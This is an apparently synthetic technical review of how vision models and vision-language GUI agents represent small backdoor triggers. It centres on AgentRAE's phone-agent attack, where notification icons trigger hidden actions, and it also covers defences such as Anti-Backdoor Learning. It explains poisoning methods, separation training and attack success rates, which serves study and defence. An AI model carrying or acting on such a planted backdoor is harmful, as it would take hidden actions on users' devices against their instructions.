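# How vision models represent small, low-salience features such as backdoor triggers

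## How vision models turn pixels into representations, and what a backdoor trigger is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. In vision models the trigger is visual, such as a coloured square in the corner of a photograph or an app icon in a phone screenshot. The model performs as expected on other images, so routine accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

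Many backdoor triggers occupy a tiny part of the image, and some are too faint for a person to notice. A vision model has to convert pixels into lists of numbers called vectors before it can classify or describe an image. These vectors make up the model's internal representation. Researchers disagree about whether a small trigger remains recognisable after that conversion, and much of the disagreement depends on how the conversion works.

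### From pixels to tokens

The standard design in current systems is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It first cuts the image into a grid of square patches. An image of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches.

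Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, the token for that patch. In the smallest standard version this vector also has 768 entries, so the step need not discard anything. The model then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. In a test with five labelled examples per class, including position information raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 64.2%.

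A 16×16-pixel trigger covers about 0.5% of such an image. If it falls exactly on one patch, it changes only one of the 196 tokens. If it is shifted by a few pixels, it straddles two or four patches, each containing part of the trigger. Either way, it changes at most four tokens at this stage, though the change to those tokens can be large.

### Attention and the residual stream

The tokens next pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest standard version. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small neural network (an MLP) that works on each token separately.

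Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the attention step the form that vision transformers still use. From every token the layer computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the key length d, turns them into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

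Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose one token out of 196 contains the trigger. If all scores are equal, that token gets a weight of 1/196, about 0.5%. If its score exceeds the others by 3, its weight rises to about 9%, and with a lead of about 5.3 it gets half of the total. The learned scores can therefore give a small trigger many times the weight its area alone would give it, or almost none.

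Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging over positions reduces effective resolution, so they ran several attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. In vision transformers, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches. A token far from a trigger can therefore receive information about it from the first layer on.

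Both steps add their results to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Information in the stream persists unless a later layer removes it. That paper developed this description for small language models, and *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) applied it to image classifiers with backdoors. However, a vector can contain a trace of the trigger that no later layer uses.

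### Summary tokens, pooling and probes

A classifier has to give one answer for the whole image, so it needs one vector to base that answer on. The original vision transformer gets this vector from a summary token, [CLS], which has no patch of its own and collects information from the other tokens through attention. The alternative is average pooling, which takes the mean of all patch tokens in the last layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two work about equally well for classification once each has a suitable learning rate.

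Mean pooling and a summary token differ more when the feature is small and local. If a trigger shifts one token and leaves the other 195 unchanged, the mean moves by 1/196 of that shift. A summary token has no fixed divisor, because attention determines how much each patch contributes. The 1/196 figure is a worst case, since attention may have copied the trigger's effect into many tokens by the last layer, which would move the mean much further.

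How closely each token still matches its own part of the image depends on how the model was trained. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared final-layer tokens with the image patches at each position. In models with a summary token, tokens from the interior of the image still resembled their own patch most closely, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. In a model that used average pooling, tokens were much less closely tied to their own patches.

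They checked the result with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, without changing the model, to find out what the vectors contain. A probe on one patch token from a summary-token model was poor at classifying the whole image, presumably because the token still described mainly its own patch. In the top layer of the average-pooling model, a probe on one token did about as well as a probe on all the tokens pooled together. So when a probe fails to find a feature in a pooled vector, the model may still hold that feature in single tokens.

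### Convolutional networks

Much of the older research on backdoors used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each unit in such a network depends only on a limited region of the input, called its receptive field, which grows with depth. In a worked example from *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), the receptive field is 7 × 7 pixels after three layers of 3 × 3 filters.

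Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of that region roughly like a bell curve. With n layers of k × k filters and equal weights, the standard deviation of that curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide but a standard deviation of under 4 pixels. Real networks enlarge the field by reducing the resolution between layers.

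A convolutional network therefore processes a small patch locally at first and gradually combines it with the rest of the image, whereas a vision transformer can mix distant regions from the start. Standard residual networks, a common type of convolutional network, also end with average pooling, so they may dilute the patch's signal too.

### How a language model receives an image

A vision-language model answers questions about images in text. Its vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into tokens that a language model processes alongside the words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced a simple version in which a single learned matrix converts the encoder's patch features into vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The later Qwen2.5-VL uses a small network instead, and the patch vectors then enter the language model's context "like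 the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

Such a model doesn't have to reduce the image to one vector, but it may still compress it. Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so a trigger that fills one cell of the block shares its token with three neighbouring cells. The merger is learned, so it may keep more or less of any one cell than a plain average would.

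Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. This does not always give the language model a sharper view of small details. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three implementations and finds that only the original DeepStack adds tokens or resolution, using enlarged crops. Qwen3-VL's extra features come from other depths of the encoder but keep the same grid.

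Vision-language models also drive GUI agents, which operate a phone or computer by reading screenshots and choosing actions such as a tap or a swipe. *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a policy that maps an instruction, the current screenshot and the history so far to the next action. A backdoor in a GUI agent changes the agent's actions, rather than a label as in a classifier.

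### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A road-sign classifier might be trained on 50,000 photographs, 500 of which contain a small yellow square and are labeled "stop sign" regardless of the sign they show. The trained model would classify ordinary signs correctly but label a speed-limit sign with the yellow square as a stop sign. The square is the trigger, and the learned association between the square and the "stop sign" label is the backdoor.

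Researchers describe such a case with a few measures, which Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) set out for image classifiers in *SoK*. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, here 500/50,000 or 1%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. If the model answers "stop sign" for 940 out of 1,000 other signs with the square on them, the rate is 94%. Real stop signs should be left out of this test, because correct answers would inflate the figure. A third measure, the drop in accuracy on clean images, shows how much the backdoor harms the model's normal performance.

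Experimental conditions vary widely between studies. Abad and colleagues tabulated earlier work in which poisoning rates range from 0.5% to 50%, and trigger sizes range from a single pixel, in the early BadNets attack, to a quarter of the image. Two papers that both report on "small triggers" may therefore describe very different experiments.

Triggers also differ in how they are distributed over the image. A localised patch, like the yellow square, changes some pixels strongly and leaves the rest unchanged. Other attacks blend a faint picture into the whole image or warp it very slightly everywhere. In a vision transformer, a localised patch enters through a few tokens, while a faint pattern across the whole image slightly alters nearly all of them, and the model may have to detect a different fragment of the pattern in each. Karayalçin and colleagues also distinguish fixed patterns from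 input-dependent ones, which differ from image to image.

### What makes a trigger low in salience

"Low salience" can refer to any of three quantities, and a trigger may be low in one and high in another.

Area is the share of the image that the trigger covers. A 60 by 60 pixel icon covers 0.14% of a 1080 by 2400 pixel phone screen.

Contrast is how much the trigger changes the image's pixel values. A white square has the greatest possible contrast on a black car and none on a white wall. A pattern mixed in across a photograph's full area at 5% strength changes each colour value by at most about 13 on the 0–255 scale.

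How distinctive a feature is depends on whether it differs in kind from its surroundings, rather than on how bright it is. A yellow square is distinctive on a road sign because it is unusual there. A messaging icon in a row of other icons is less distinctive, even if it is just as bright and sharp, because it has the same size, shape and style as its neighbours.

App icons sit inside a carrier, a larger visual element such as the notification frame. A screenshot with a notification differs from one without it mainly because of the frame. Isolating the icon requires keeping the frame and swapping only the icon, which is a much harder comparison for the model. Anyone who claims that a model does or does not register a trigger therefore needs to state what the triggered images were compared with.

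### Stable and separable

The dispute is often about whether a trigger's representation is "stable and separable", a phrase from AgentRAE. Luo and colleagues say that simple poisoning fails to achieve this with small icons. The two words need separate definitions.

A feature is stable if it shifts the internal vector in much the same direction whatever image it appears in. For a trigger, each shift can be measured by taking two images that are identical except for the trigger and subtracting the clean image's vector from the triggered image's. Karayalçin and colleagues average these shifts across pairs to get a single "trigger direction". Even an unstable feature has an average shift, so the test of stability is how closely the individual shifts align with the average. If the shifts for two pairs are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and the cosine of the angle between each shift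 and the average is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. If the shifts are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1) and the cosine is only 0.32.

Two groups of inputs are separable if some boundary divides their vectors. They are linearly separable if there is a weight vector w and a number c such that w·h + c is positive for every triggered vector h and negative for every clean one. A linear probe is fitted to find such a boundary. It must be tested on images it was not fitted to, because in a space of 768 dimensions a flat boundary can split almost any 769 points into two groups, however they are labeled.

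The silhouette score asks for more. For one vector, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its own group, and b its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a whole set is the mean over all its vectors. Values near 1 mean tight, distant clusters, values near 0 mean overlap, and negative values mean that vectors lie closer to the other group than to their own. Put two clean images at 0 and 2 on a line and two triggered ones at 5 and 7. For the image at 5, a is 2 and b is (5 + 3)/2 = 4, so s is 0.5. The image at 7 scores 0.67, and by symmetry the mean over all four is 0.58.

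If the images also differ strongly in content, the clean ones might be at (0, 0) and (0, 20) and the triggered ones at (1, 0) and (1, 20). The trigger adds exactly (1, 0) each time, so it is perfectly stable and easy to find, and a vertical line at 0.5 separates the groups without error. But for every point a is 20 and b is about 10.5, which gives a silhouette score of −0.47, so the trigger looks lost among the image content by that measure.

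Some researchers think the rest of the image obscures small, low-salience triggers, so that they leave no stable, separable trace unless an attacker takes special measures in training. Others think such triggers are among the easiest features for a model to learn. The two views come from different bodies of work, and their proponents have mostly not responded to each other.

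## The view that small triggers are drowned out by the rest of the image

AgentRAE, a study of phone agents that Luo and colleagues published in March 2026, makes the clearest case for this view. Its triggers are ordinary app icons, such as those of TikTok, Discord and WeChat, inside message notifications, and each icon has its own target action. Luo and colleagues report that plain poisoning, which only adds triggered screenshots to the training data, often fails to teach an agent to link each icon to its action reliably. They attribute this failure to how the agent represents a screen.

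### The argument from AgentRAE

An attacker who uses notifications has little control over how the trigger looks, because the phone's operating system draws the frame and fixes the size and style of the icon. The icons are therefore small and look alike. They also appear in the same notification frame, which changes the screenshot far more than the icon does, and the message text adds further noise. Luo and colleagues conclude that screenshots with different icons have overlapping vectors. The agent is then trained to take different actions for inputs that it represents in nearly the same way.

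They write the argument as a sum:

φ(x) = φ_shared(x) + φ_trigger(x), with ‖φ_shared(x)‖ ≫ ‖φ_trigger(x)‖

Here φ(x) is the vector for screenshot x, and double bars denote a vector's length. The shared part holds the dominant features, especially the notification frame, and the trigger part holds whatever is specific to the icon. Luo and colleagues infer the inequality from the icons' small size. They call their analysis heuristic and measure neither part.

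### How much of the input an icon occupies

A rough estimate shows why the inequality is plausible. Luo and colleagues trained on screenshots of 1080 by 2400 pixels and built their agents from an existing vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Chat. They don't report the size of the icons or the size at which the model receives a screenshot, so this estimate assumes that an icon measures 60 by 60 pixels and that the model shrinks every screenshot to 448 by 448 pixels and cuts it into 14-pixel patches. This gives a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patches. The icon covers 0.14% of the screen, or about 1.4 patches.

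Squeezing a tall screen into a square also distorts the image. The icon is then about 25 pixels wide and 11 high, which leaves fewer than 300 pixels to tell one logo from another. Depending on where the icon falls on the grid, it touches two to six patches and shares them with parts of the frame. A frame measuring 1000 by 200 pixels before resizing would cover about 79 patches, or 56 times the icon's area.

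### What averaging does to a small change

A small trigger can survive the patch embedding, which can preserve everything inside a patch. Averaging over many tokens, as average pooling does, can drown it out. Luo and colleagues' training method also averages, using the mean of the agent's final-layer vectors.

Let m be the mean of N token vectors for a clean image. If a trigger shifts k of those tokens by the same vector δ and leaves the others alone, the new mean is

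m′ = m + (k/N) δ

Whether anything can detect this movement depends on how much the mean m varies between screenshots for other reasons. In an invented example, a trigger shifts 2 of 256 tokens by a distance of 10, and m otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the same direction. The trigger then moves m by 2/256 × 10, or 0.078, which is about 0.8 standard deviations. If m follows a bell curve both with and without the trigger, and the two groups of images are equally common, the best possible cut-off sorts 65% of images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

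In this example, the trigger is hard to detect mainly because the tokens are averaged. If the tokens vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.1 in the mean of 256 tokens corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.6 in each token, because 1.6/√256 = 0.1. The trigger would then stand out by more than six standard deviations in each of the two tokens it affects.

The case is stronger for real screenshots, because tokens from the same screenshot don't vary independently. A dark colour scheme, for example, shifts many of them together, and averaging can't cancel this shared variation. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.1, the spread of the mean rises from 0.1 to about 0.51. The separation then drops to 0.15 standard deviations, and the best cut-off classifies only 53% of images correctly.

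The calculation assumes that the trigger still affects only two tokens when the averaging happens. If attention has copied the full shift into 50 tokens by then, the separation is 3.8 standard deviations even with the correlation.

### When a large background does harm

The inequality in AgentRAE compares lengths, but length alone doesn't determine whether a linear readout, such as a linear probe, can detect a trigger. Suppose a clean screenshot has the vector c + v and a triggered one has c + v + t, where c is the same for every screenshot, v varies around zero, and t is the trigger's contribution. However large c is, it adds the same amount to the readout's weighted sum for every screenshot, so moving the threshold cancels it.

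The variable part matters. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of v, which records how strongly the background varies in each direction. The best linear readout separates the two groups by

d = √(tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t)

standard deviations, and c does not appear in the formula. For example, let c be (1000, 0) and t be (0, 1), and let the second coordinate otherwise vary by 0.1. The shared part is a thousand times as long as the trigger part, yet the second coordinate separates the groups by 10 standard deviations. Now set c to zero and let the background vary by 5 in every direction. The shared part is then only a few times as long as the trigger part, but the separation falls to 0.2.

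Background variation hides a trigger only when it lies along the trigger's own direction, and even then a readout along a different direction can sometimes detect the trigger. If the trigger adds (1, 1) and the background has a standard deviation of 50 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, a readout that uses only the second coordinate separates images with and without the trigger by 10 standard deviations.

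For an attacker, the app behind the notification and the text of the message are therefore likelier sources of harmful variation than the notification frame, because they change from one screenshot to the next. The frame looks much the same every time, so it resembles the constant c. Luo and colleagues, however, attribute most of the problem to the frame.

A large constant can still slow learning, which may be the best defence of Luo and colleagues' inequality. When plain gradient descent fits a linear readout by least squares, its speed along any direction depends on the squared size of the signal there, and the largest signal limits the step size. If the shared part is 100 times as long as the trigger part, learning the trigger can take on the order of 10,000 times as many steps. Training might therefore stop before the model has learned to read the trigger, even though it is perfectly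 readable in principle. This fits their term for the problem, "underfitting". Modern networks rescale their internal vectors, and AgentRAE's optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the step for each weight, so the actual slowdown is probably much smaller.

### What plain poisoning achieved

Luo and colleagues tested four agents. SeeClick-aitw was trained on the AITW dataset, and three versions of OdysseyAgent were trained on different splits of the GUIOdyssey dataset. The researchers first paired three icons with three actions: declaring the task complete, going to the home screen, and clicking a fixed point.

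The study compared plain poisoning with its full method, which adds separation training. Before the agent learns any target action, this training pulls together the vectors of screenshots with the same icon and pushes apart those with different icons. The full method also adds notifications with harmless icons to the clean examples in the later training data, and weights clean and triggered examples against each other. On the three OdysseyAgent versions, the study also tested a variant with these data and weighting changes but without the separation training.

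| Agent | Plain poisoning | Changed data and weighting only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick-aitw | 72.09% | not reported | 95.59% |
| OdysseyAgent-App | 82.42% | 86.01% | 95.87% |
| OdysseyAgent-Task | 36.55% | 75.74% | 91.93% |
| OdysseyAgent-Random | 76.29% | 82.09% | 90.19% |

The figures are average attack success rates over the three icons. (For SeeClick-aitw, the running text of the paper gives 92.48% for the full method instead of 95.59%.)

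An agent that reacted to the notification frame but ignored the icon could only guess among the three actions, so its average success rate would be about 33%. In the column for plain poisoning, OdysseyAgent-Task comes close to that, with rates of 29%, 37% and 44% for the three actions. These rates would fit an agent for which the frame had drowned out the icons, but also one that recognises the icons and usually carries on with its task. Luo and colleagues don't report which wrong actions the agent took.

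The other three agents reached 72% to 82%, which required telling the icons apart. Plain poisoning therefore taught three of the four agents to distinguish small, similar icons inside an identical frame, though less reliably than the full method did.

The results with more icons are harder to explain simply. Luo and colleagues repeated the test with nine icons, although they list results for only seven actions on SeeClick-aitw. The success rate of plain poisoning fell from 82% to 19.60% on OdysseyAgent-App but more than doubled to 79.69% on Task. It was 34.54% on Random and 92.24% on SeeClick-aitw. If the icons were too small to register on Task, adding six more should not have helped. Luo and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of these changes may come from unstable training.

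The false positive rate gives better evidence that the carrier, here the notification, can dominate the icon inside it. This rate is the share of notifications with harmless icons that set off an attack action. In the nine-icon test, plain poisoning produced a rate of 55% on OdysseyAgent-Task and 88% on SeeClick-aitw, which evidently treated almost any notification as a trigger. The full method cut these rates to 25% and 11%.

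However, that agent also chose the right action for each trained icon in 66% to 99% of cases, so it could distinguish the icons it had learned but had no category for the rest. The training data explain this at least as well as the icons' size does. If notifications appear only alongside attack actions in training, their frame is a reliable cue, and training does not discourage the agent from using it.

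### How much of the gain comes from separation

The variant without separation training shows that separation accounts for only part of the improvement. On OdysseyAgent-Task, the full method raised success by 55 points over plain poisoning. The changed data and weighting contributed 39 of those points, and separation contributed the other 16. Separation contributed 10 of 13 points on App and 8 of 14 on Random. These are useful gains in the direction Luo and colleagues predicted, but agents trained without separation still succeeded in 76% to 86% of cases.

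The training details make that result stronger evidence against the view that small triggers are drowned out. According to the paper, the stage that teaches target actions updates the linear layers of the language model. If the vision encoder stayed fixed in the variant without separation, its output must already have differed from icon to icon, because otherwise the language model could not have learned to respond differently to each icon.

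Luo and colleagues also varied the strength of the separation training on OdysseyAgent-Random. For each setting, they recorded the silhouette score by icon, the share of correct steps on clean tasks before the backdoor training, and the attack success rate after it.

| Silhouette score | Attack success rate | Correct steps on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (no separation training) | 82.09% | 74.88% |
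| 0.35 | 73.53% | 73.40% |
| 0.72 | 77.67% | 72.96% |
| 0.98 | 90.19% | 73.06% |

Raising the separation score from 0.03 to 0.72 made the attack less effective, and separation training helped only when the separation was near-perfect. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the score alone can't predict the attack's success. They suggest that success also depends on how well the agent still performs clean tasks, and that weak separation training harms this performance without separating the icons enough to compensate.

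The four settings barely test that suggestion. It yields a definite prediction only when one setting beats another on both measures, which happens in just one of the six possible pairs, when the score goes from 0.72 to 0.98. Clean performance also differs by less than half a point among the three settings with separation training, while attack success differs by almost 17 points. Luo and colleagues describe the investigation as preliminary.

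The score of 0.03 describes the agent before it was trained to react to the icons, so it does not show that plain poisoning leaves them mixed together. An agent with no reason to distinguish a TikTok icon from a Discord icon would not be expected to group screenshots by icon, and after training, the same agent reached 82% success. Luo and colleagues report no score for an agent after plain poisoning, so their claim that plain poisoning fails to produce separable representations is based on the lower success rates.

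The score may also understate what the agent represents. Luo and colleagues don't say which vectors they scored, but their separation training uses averages of final-layer vectors, and the scores presumably do too. Averaging dilutes a local change, and variation in the rest of the screen can lower the silhouette score even for a perfectly stable trigger. The paper's two-dimensional t-SNE plot has a similar limitation. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together, so screenshots of the same app can cluster regardless of their icons.

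Luo and colleagues call the problem "attention failure on small triggers," though they report no measurements of attention. Their experiments show that plain poisoning is unreliable with notification icons, but don't establish where in the agent the difficulty arises.

### Backgrounds in ordinary image classifiers

Research on models without backdoors gives the view some independent support. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers on photographs with replaced backgrounds. In one version the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and in another it was random. The paper calls the difference in accuracy between the two versions the background gap. Models could classify many images from the background alone, and a background from the wrong class could mislead them.

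Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested 32 networks on 31,801 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. When they painted the object white, ResNet-18, a small network, still labelled 0.89% of the images correctly, compared with 5.88% for the strongest network they list. Better networks thus made more use of backgrounds, although the background was rarely enough by itself. Better networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and replaced the background, so relying more on context did not mean recognising objects less well.

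The photographs excluded from the data are more relevant to small triggers. In these, the object filled less than 5% of the image. Most networks still gave the right answer when the object was masked, and most failed when given the object alone. An icon that fills 0.14% of a screen is far below the 5% limit.

The comparison is imperfect because a network can learn to infer a ping-pong ball from its usual surroundings, such as a table and a bat. If an attacker puts the same icon on many unrelated screens, the rest of the screen doesn't predict the target action. The background can still add noise, but the network can't rely on it instead of the icon, unless the notification frame appears only in triggered examples.

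More recent work confirms that backgrounds matter more as objects shrink. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested 18 versions of CLIP and related models. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images from the web to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Agarwal and colleagues edited photographs from 33 classes to change the background and the object's size, then hid groups of patches from the summary token to find which regions drove each prediction.

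For one model with 32-pixel patches, shrinking the object reduced accuracy from 55.8% to 24.2% and raised the share of errors driven by the background from 23.6% to 50.7%. A model with 16-pixel patches and the same training data lost about as much accuracy, but the share of its errors driven by the background rose only from 14.2% to 30.5%. If the rest of the image drowns out small features, smaller patches should have this advantage, because each one mixes less background with the object.

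On unedited ImageNet photographs, however, the background accounted for only 9.1% of the errors that Agarwal and colleagues examined in a standard CLIP model, while confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, accounted for 46.6%. Models may well confuse app icons in the same way, so the icons' resemblance to one another could matter more than the size of the screen around them.

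### CLIP's preference for large objects

The closest parallel to the pooling argument comes from Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*. They rendered artificial scenes from a set of 72 everyday objects, with one object in each scene larger than the others. They then found the single-object picture whose CLIP vector was most similar to that of each scene. In scenes with four objects, this picture showed the large object in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, and each small object in 2% to 18%.

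A similarity search can only return the strongest content of a vector, so Abbasi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the vectors. In four-object scenes, these identified the large object almost perfectly and each small object in 12% to 31% of cases. Part of that gap may come from the labels, which number the small objects. A classifier that could identify all three small objects but not which was number one would be right only a third of the time. Two-object scenes avoid this problem because they contain only one small object, which the classifiers identified in 26% to 42% of cases.

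Those rates are much lower than the near-perfect result for the large object, but they are above the roughly 1.4% expected from guessing among 72 objects, so the single vector still held a good deal of information about the small object. The preference for large objects was also weaker in real photographs. In a similarity search of COCO images, the largest object came first in 37% to 44% of cases, and the next largest in 28% to 30%.

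Abbasi and colleagues attribute the preference for larger objects to patch count, since a larger object fills more patches and so contributes more to the summary token. Their study of CLIP's training data suggests that captions also play a role. In a sample of 200,000 captioned web images, the captions usually mentioned the largest object early. CLIP is trained to match images to captions, so encoding objects that captions tend to leave out does little to reduce its training error. In backdoor training, the model can reduce its training error only by responding to the trigger. A small object that CLIP encodes weakly after ordinary training might therefore be encoded more strongly once the training labels depend on it.

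Other studies of CLIP find similar losses in crowded scenes. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that the more objects an image contains, the further its vector lies from the text label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the vector is about as far from those labels as that of a random-noise image. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), CLIP's response to the word "person" barely picks out the person when a plane, a motorcycle or a bus dominates the picture.

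Trained probes again recover more detail than comparisons with text do. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) used linear probes to read the attributes of particular objects from CLIP's image vectors. Accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, which is still well above chance.

Notification icons can also be harder for a model to detect because they appear near the top of the screen. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP-style models on choosing the right description of photographs containing two objects. All 17 models did worse when the main object was away from the centre. For one of the original CLIP models, accuracy dropped from 62.9% to 31.9%. Accuracy rose with the size of the object, but the gap remained in artificial images where size was held fixed. Chew and colleagues traced the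 loss to the summary token, which concentrated on the middle of the image while other tokens still attended to the object at the edge.

GUI agents don't depend on a single summary token, because their language models receive many separate image tokens. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2025) compared CLIP with vision-language models built on the same vision encoder and found that the vision-language models extracted more visual information from the encoder, partly because they use patch tokens. The pooling argument is strongest for classifiers and CLIP-style models that compress an image into one vector. It is weaker for the phone agents in AgentRAE, because the averaging is part of the researchers' separation training and the agent can use individual tokens when it chooses an action.

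## The view that small triggers are easy shortcuts

On the opposing view, a trigger's reliability matters more than its size. In a poisoned dataset, the trigger always appears with the same label and looks the same each time, and a model needs only simple features to recognise it. An ordinary object such as a stop sign is harder to recognise because its angle, lighting and wear vary, and the model has to combine its colour, shape and lettering. The model should therefore learn the trigger early in training, even if it occupies very few pixels.

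A weak signal that is the same in every training example can change a model's weights more than a strong signal that varies, because training adds up the corrections from each example. If 500 corrections of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about √500, or 22. If 500 corrections are a tenth as long, because the trigger is small, but all point the same way, their sum has a length of 50. The trigger's real advantage is smaller than this, because corrections from an ordinary class are also partly aligned.

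### How fast models learn triggers

The view goes back to BadNets, an attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described in 2017. They added tiny patterns, such as a single pixel or a small checkerboard, to training images and changed the labels. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) note in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that square patches of this kind can produce models with almost perfect accuracy on both clean and triggered images.

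*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly a network learned the triggers of nine attacks, which the success rate at the end of training doesn't show. The researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and trained a convolutional network on it. For every attack, the training loss, a measure of the network's error, fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. For six of the nine, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates.

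Even poisoning 0.5% of the training images (250 of 50,000) was enough for four of the six attacks to succeed almost every time.

Li and colleagues then built a defence on this difference in speed, which is a harder test of the finding than a loss curve. Early in training, they pushed an example's loss back up whenever it fell below 0.5, the level at which the model gives the training label a probability of about 61%. The loss on poisoned examples tended to fall below 0.5 anyway. They then selected the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trained the model to unlearn them. Attack success dropped close to chance, and the method worked even when half the data were poisoned, so the fastest-learned examples were probably mostly poisoned.

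This is good evidence that models learn many backdoors quickly, but it is less conclusive about small triggers. Some of the nine attacks use patterns that cover the whole image. Li and colleagues also trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping or flipping training images, because it hinders backdoors. Cropping can move a corner patch or cut it off, so the trigger no longer looks the same every time.

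The evidence also depends on which attacks are tested. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, since otherwise the attack would fail or need far more poisoned data. But researchers mostly publish attacks that work, so a survey of published attacks will include few triggers that models struggle to learn. An earlier study found that, early in training, networks were more accurate on clean examples than on poisoned ones. Li and colleagues point out that it covered only simple BadNets attacks, but those attacks use the small patches at issue here. In their own BadNets test, though, networks did learn the poisoned examples faster.

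*Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) found a larger exception. When the same defence was applied to pretrained language models, at most 15.6% of the examples it isolated were poisoned, and attack success stayed between 67% and 91%. The paper concluded that the fast learning of triggers "mainly holds for models trained from scratch in computer vision tasks". A pretrained model already has features that suit the main task, so it may learn that task first. These experiments used text models, but phone agents are also fine-tuned from pretrained models, so the finding that triggers are learned quickly may not apply to them.

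### What the first layers can already recognise

Tang and colleagues also tested where in a pretrained vision network a trigger becomes recognisable. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and kept its weights frozen, so it never learned anything about the triggers. They then poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with either a 3 by 3 pixel white square in the bottom-right corner or a black line 3 pixels wide along the bottom. They made both triggers faint by blending them into the image at 20% strength. Under the white square, a mid-grey pixel value of 128 becomes about 153.

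Tang and colleagues divided the network into five sections and trained a one-layer classifier on the features from each. Features from the lower sections were enough to recognise either trigger but not to do the main task of sorting photographs into ten classes. So recognising these triggers takes only the simple features that a network computes first. The paper shows the result as training curves and gives no accuracies for the individual sections.

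Their defence gives firmer numbers. It adds a small classifier that uses only features from the first section and learns the trigger quickly. The main network then ignores training examples that this classifier fits easily. Attack success fell from 100% to 8.81% for the white square and 10.81% for the black line. (The running text puts both below 10%.)

The set-up favoured small triggers in two ways. First, the classifiers received features on a 7 by 7 grid instead of a single average. If VGG-16 processed the photographs at their original size, each grid cell was about 6 pixels wide, so the square filled about a quarter of its cell, compared with 0.9% of the whole image. Second, the triggers never moved, so a classifier could rely on the same few cells.

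### Predictive but not always available

A feature can reliably predict the label and still be hard for a network to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use "predictivity" for how well a feature predicts the label and "availability" for how easily a network can extract it. They count size as part of availability, so both sides can use their theory.

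They created artificial data with two features, a core feature and a shortcut. Each feature is a number that averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Predictivity is the probability that the number's sign matches the class, so a μ of 1.28 gives 90%. They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor a and added the result to the input along that feature's own direction. Increasing a makes the feature more available. A simpler encoding also makes it more available, because the network has less of the encoding to reverse.

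Networks with nonlinear layers relied more on the more available feature than a statistically optimal classifier would. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured that feature even if it was less predictive. The bias grew with depth, while linear models were relatively free of it.

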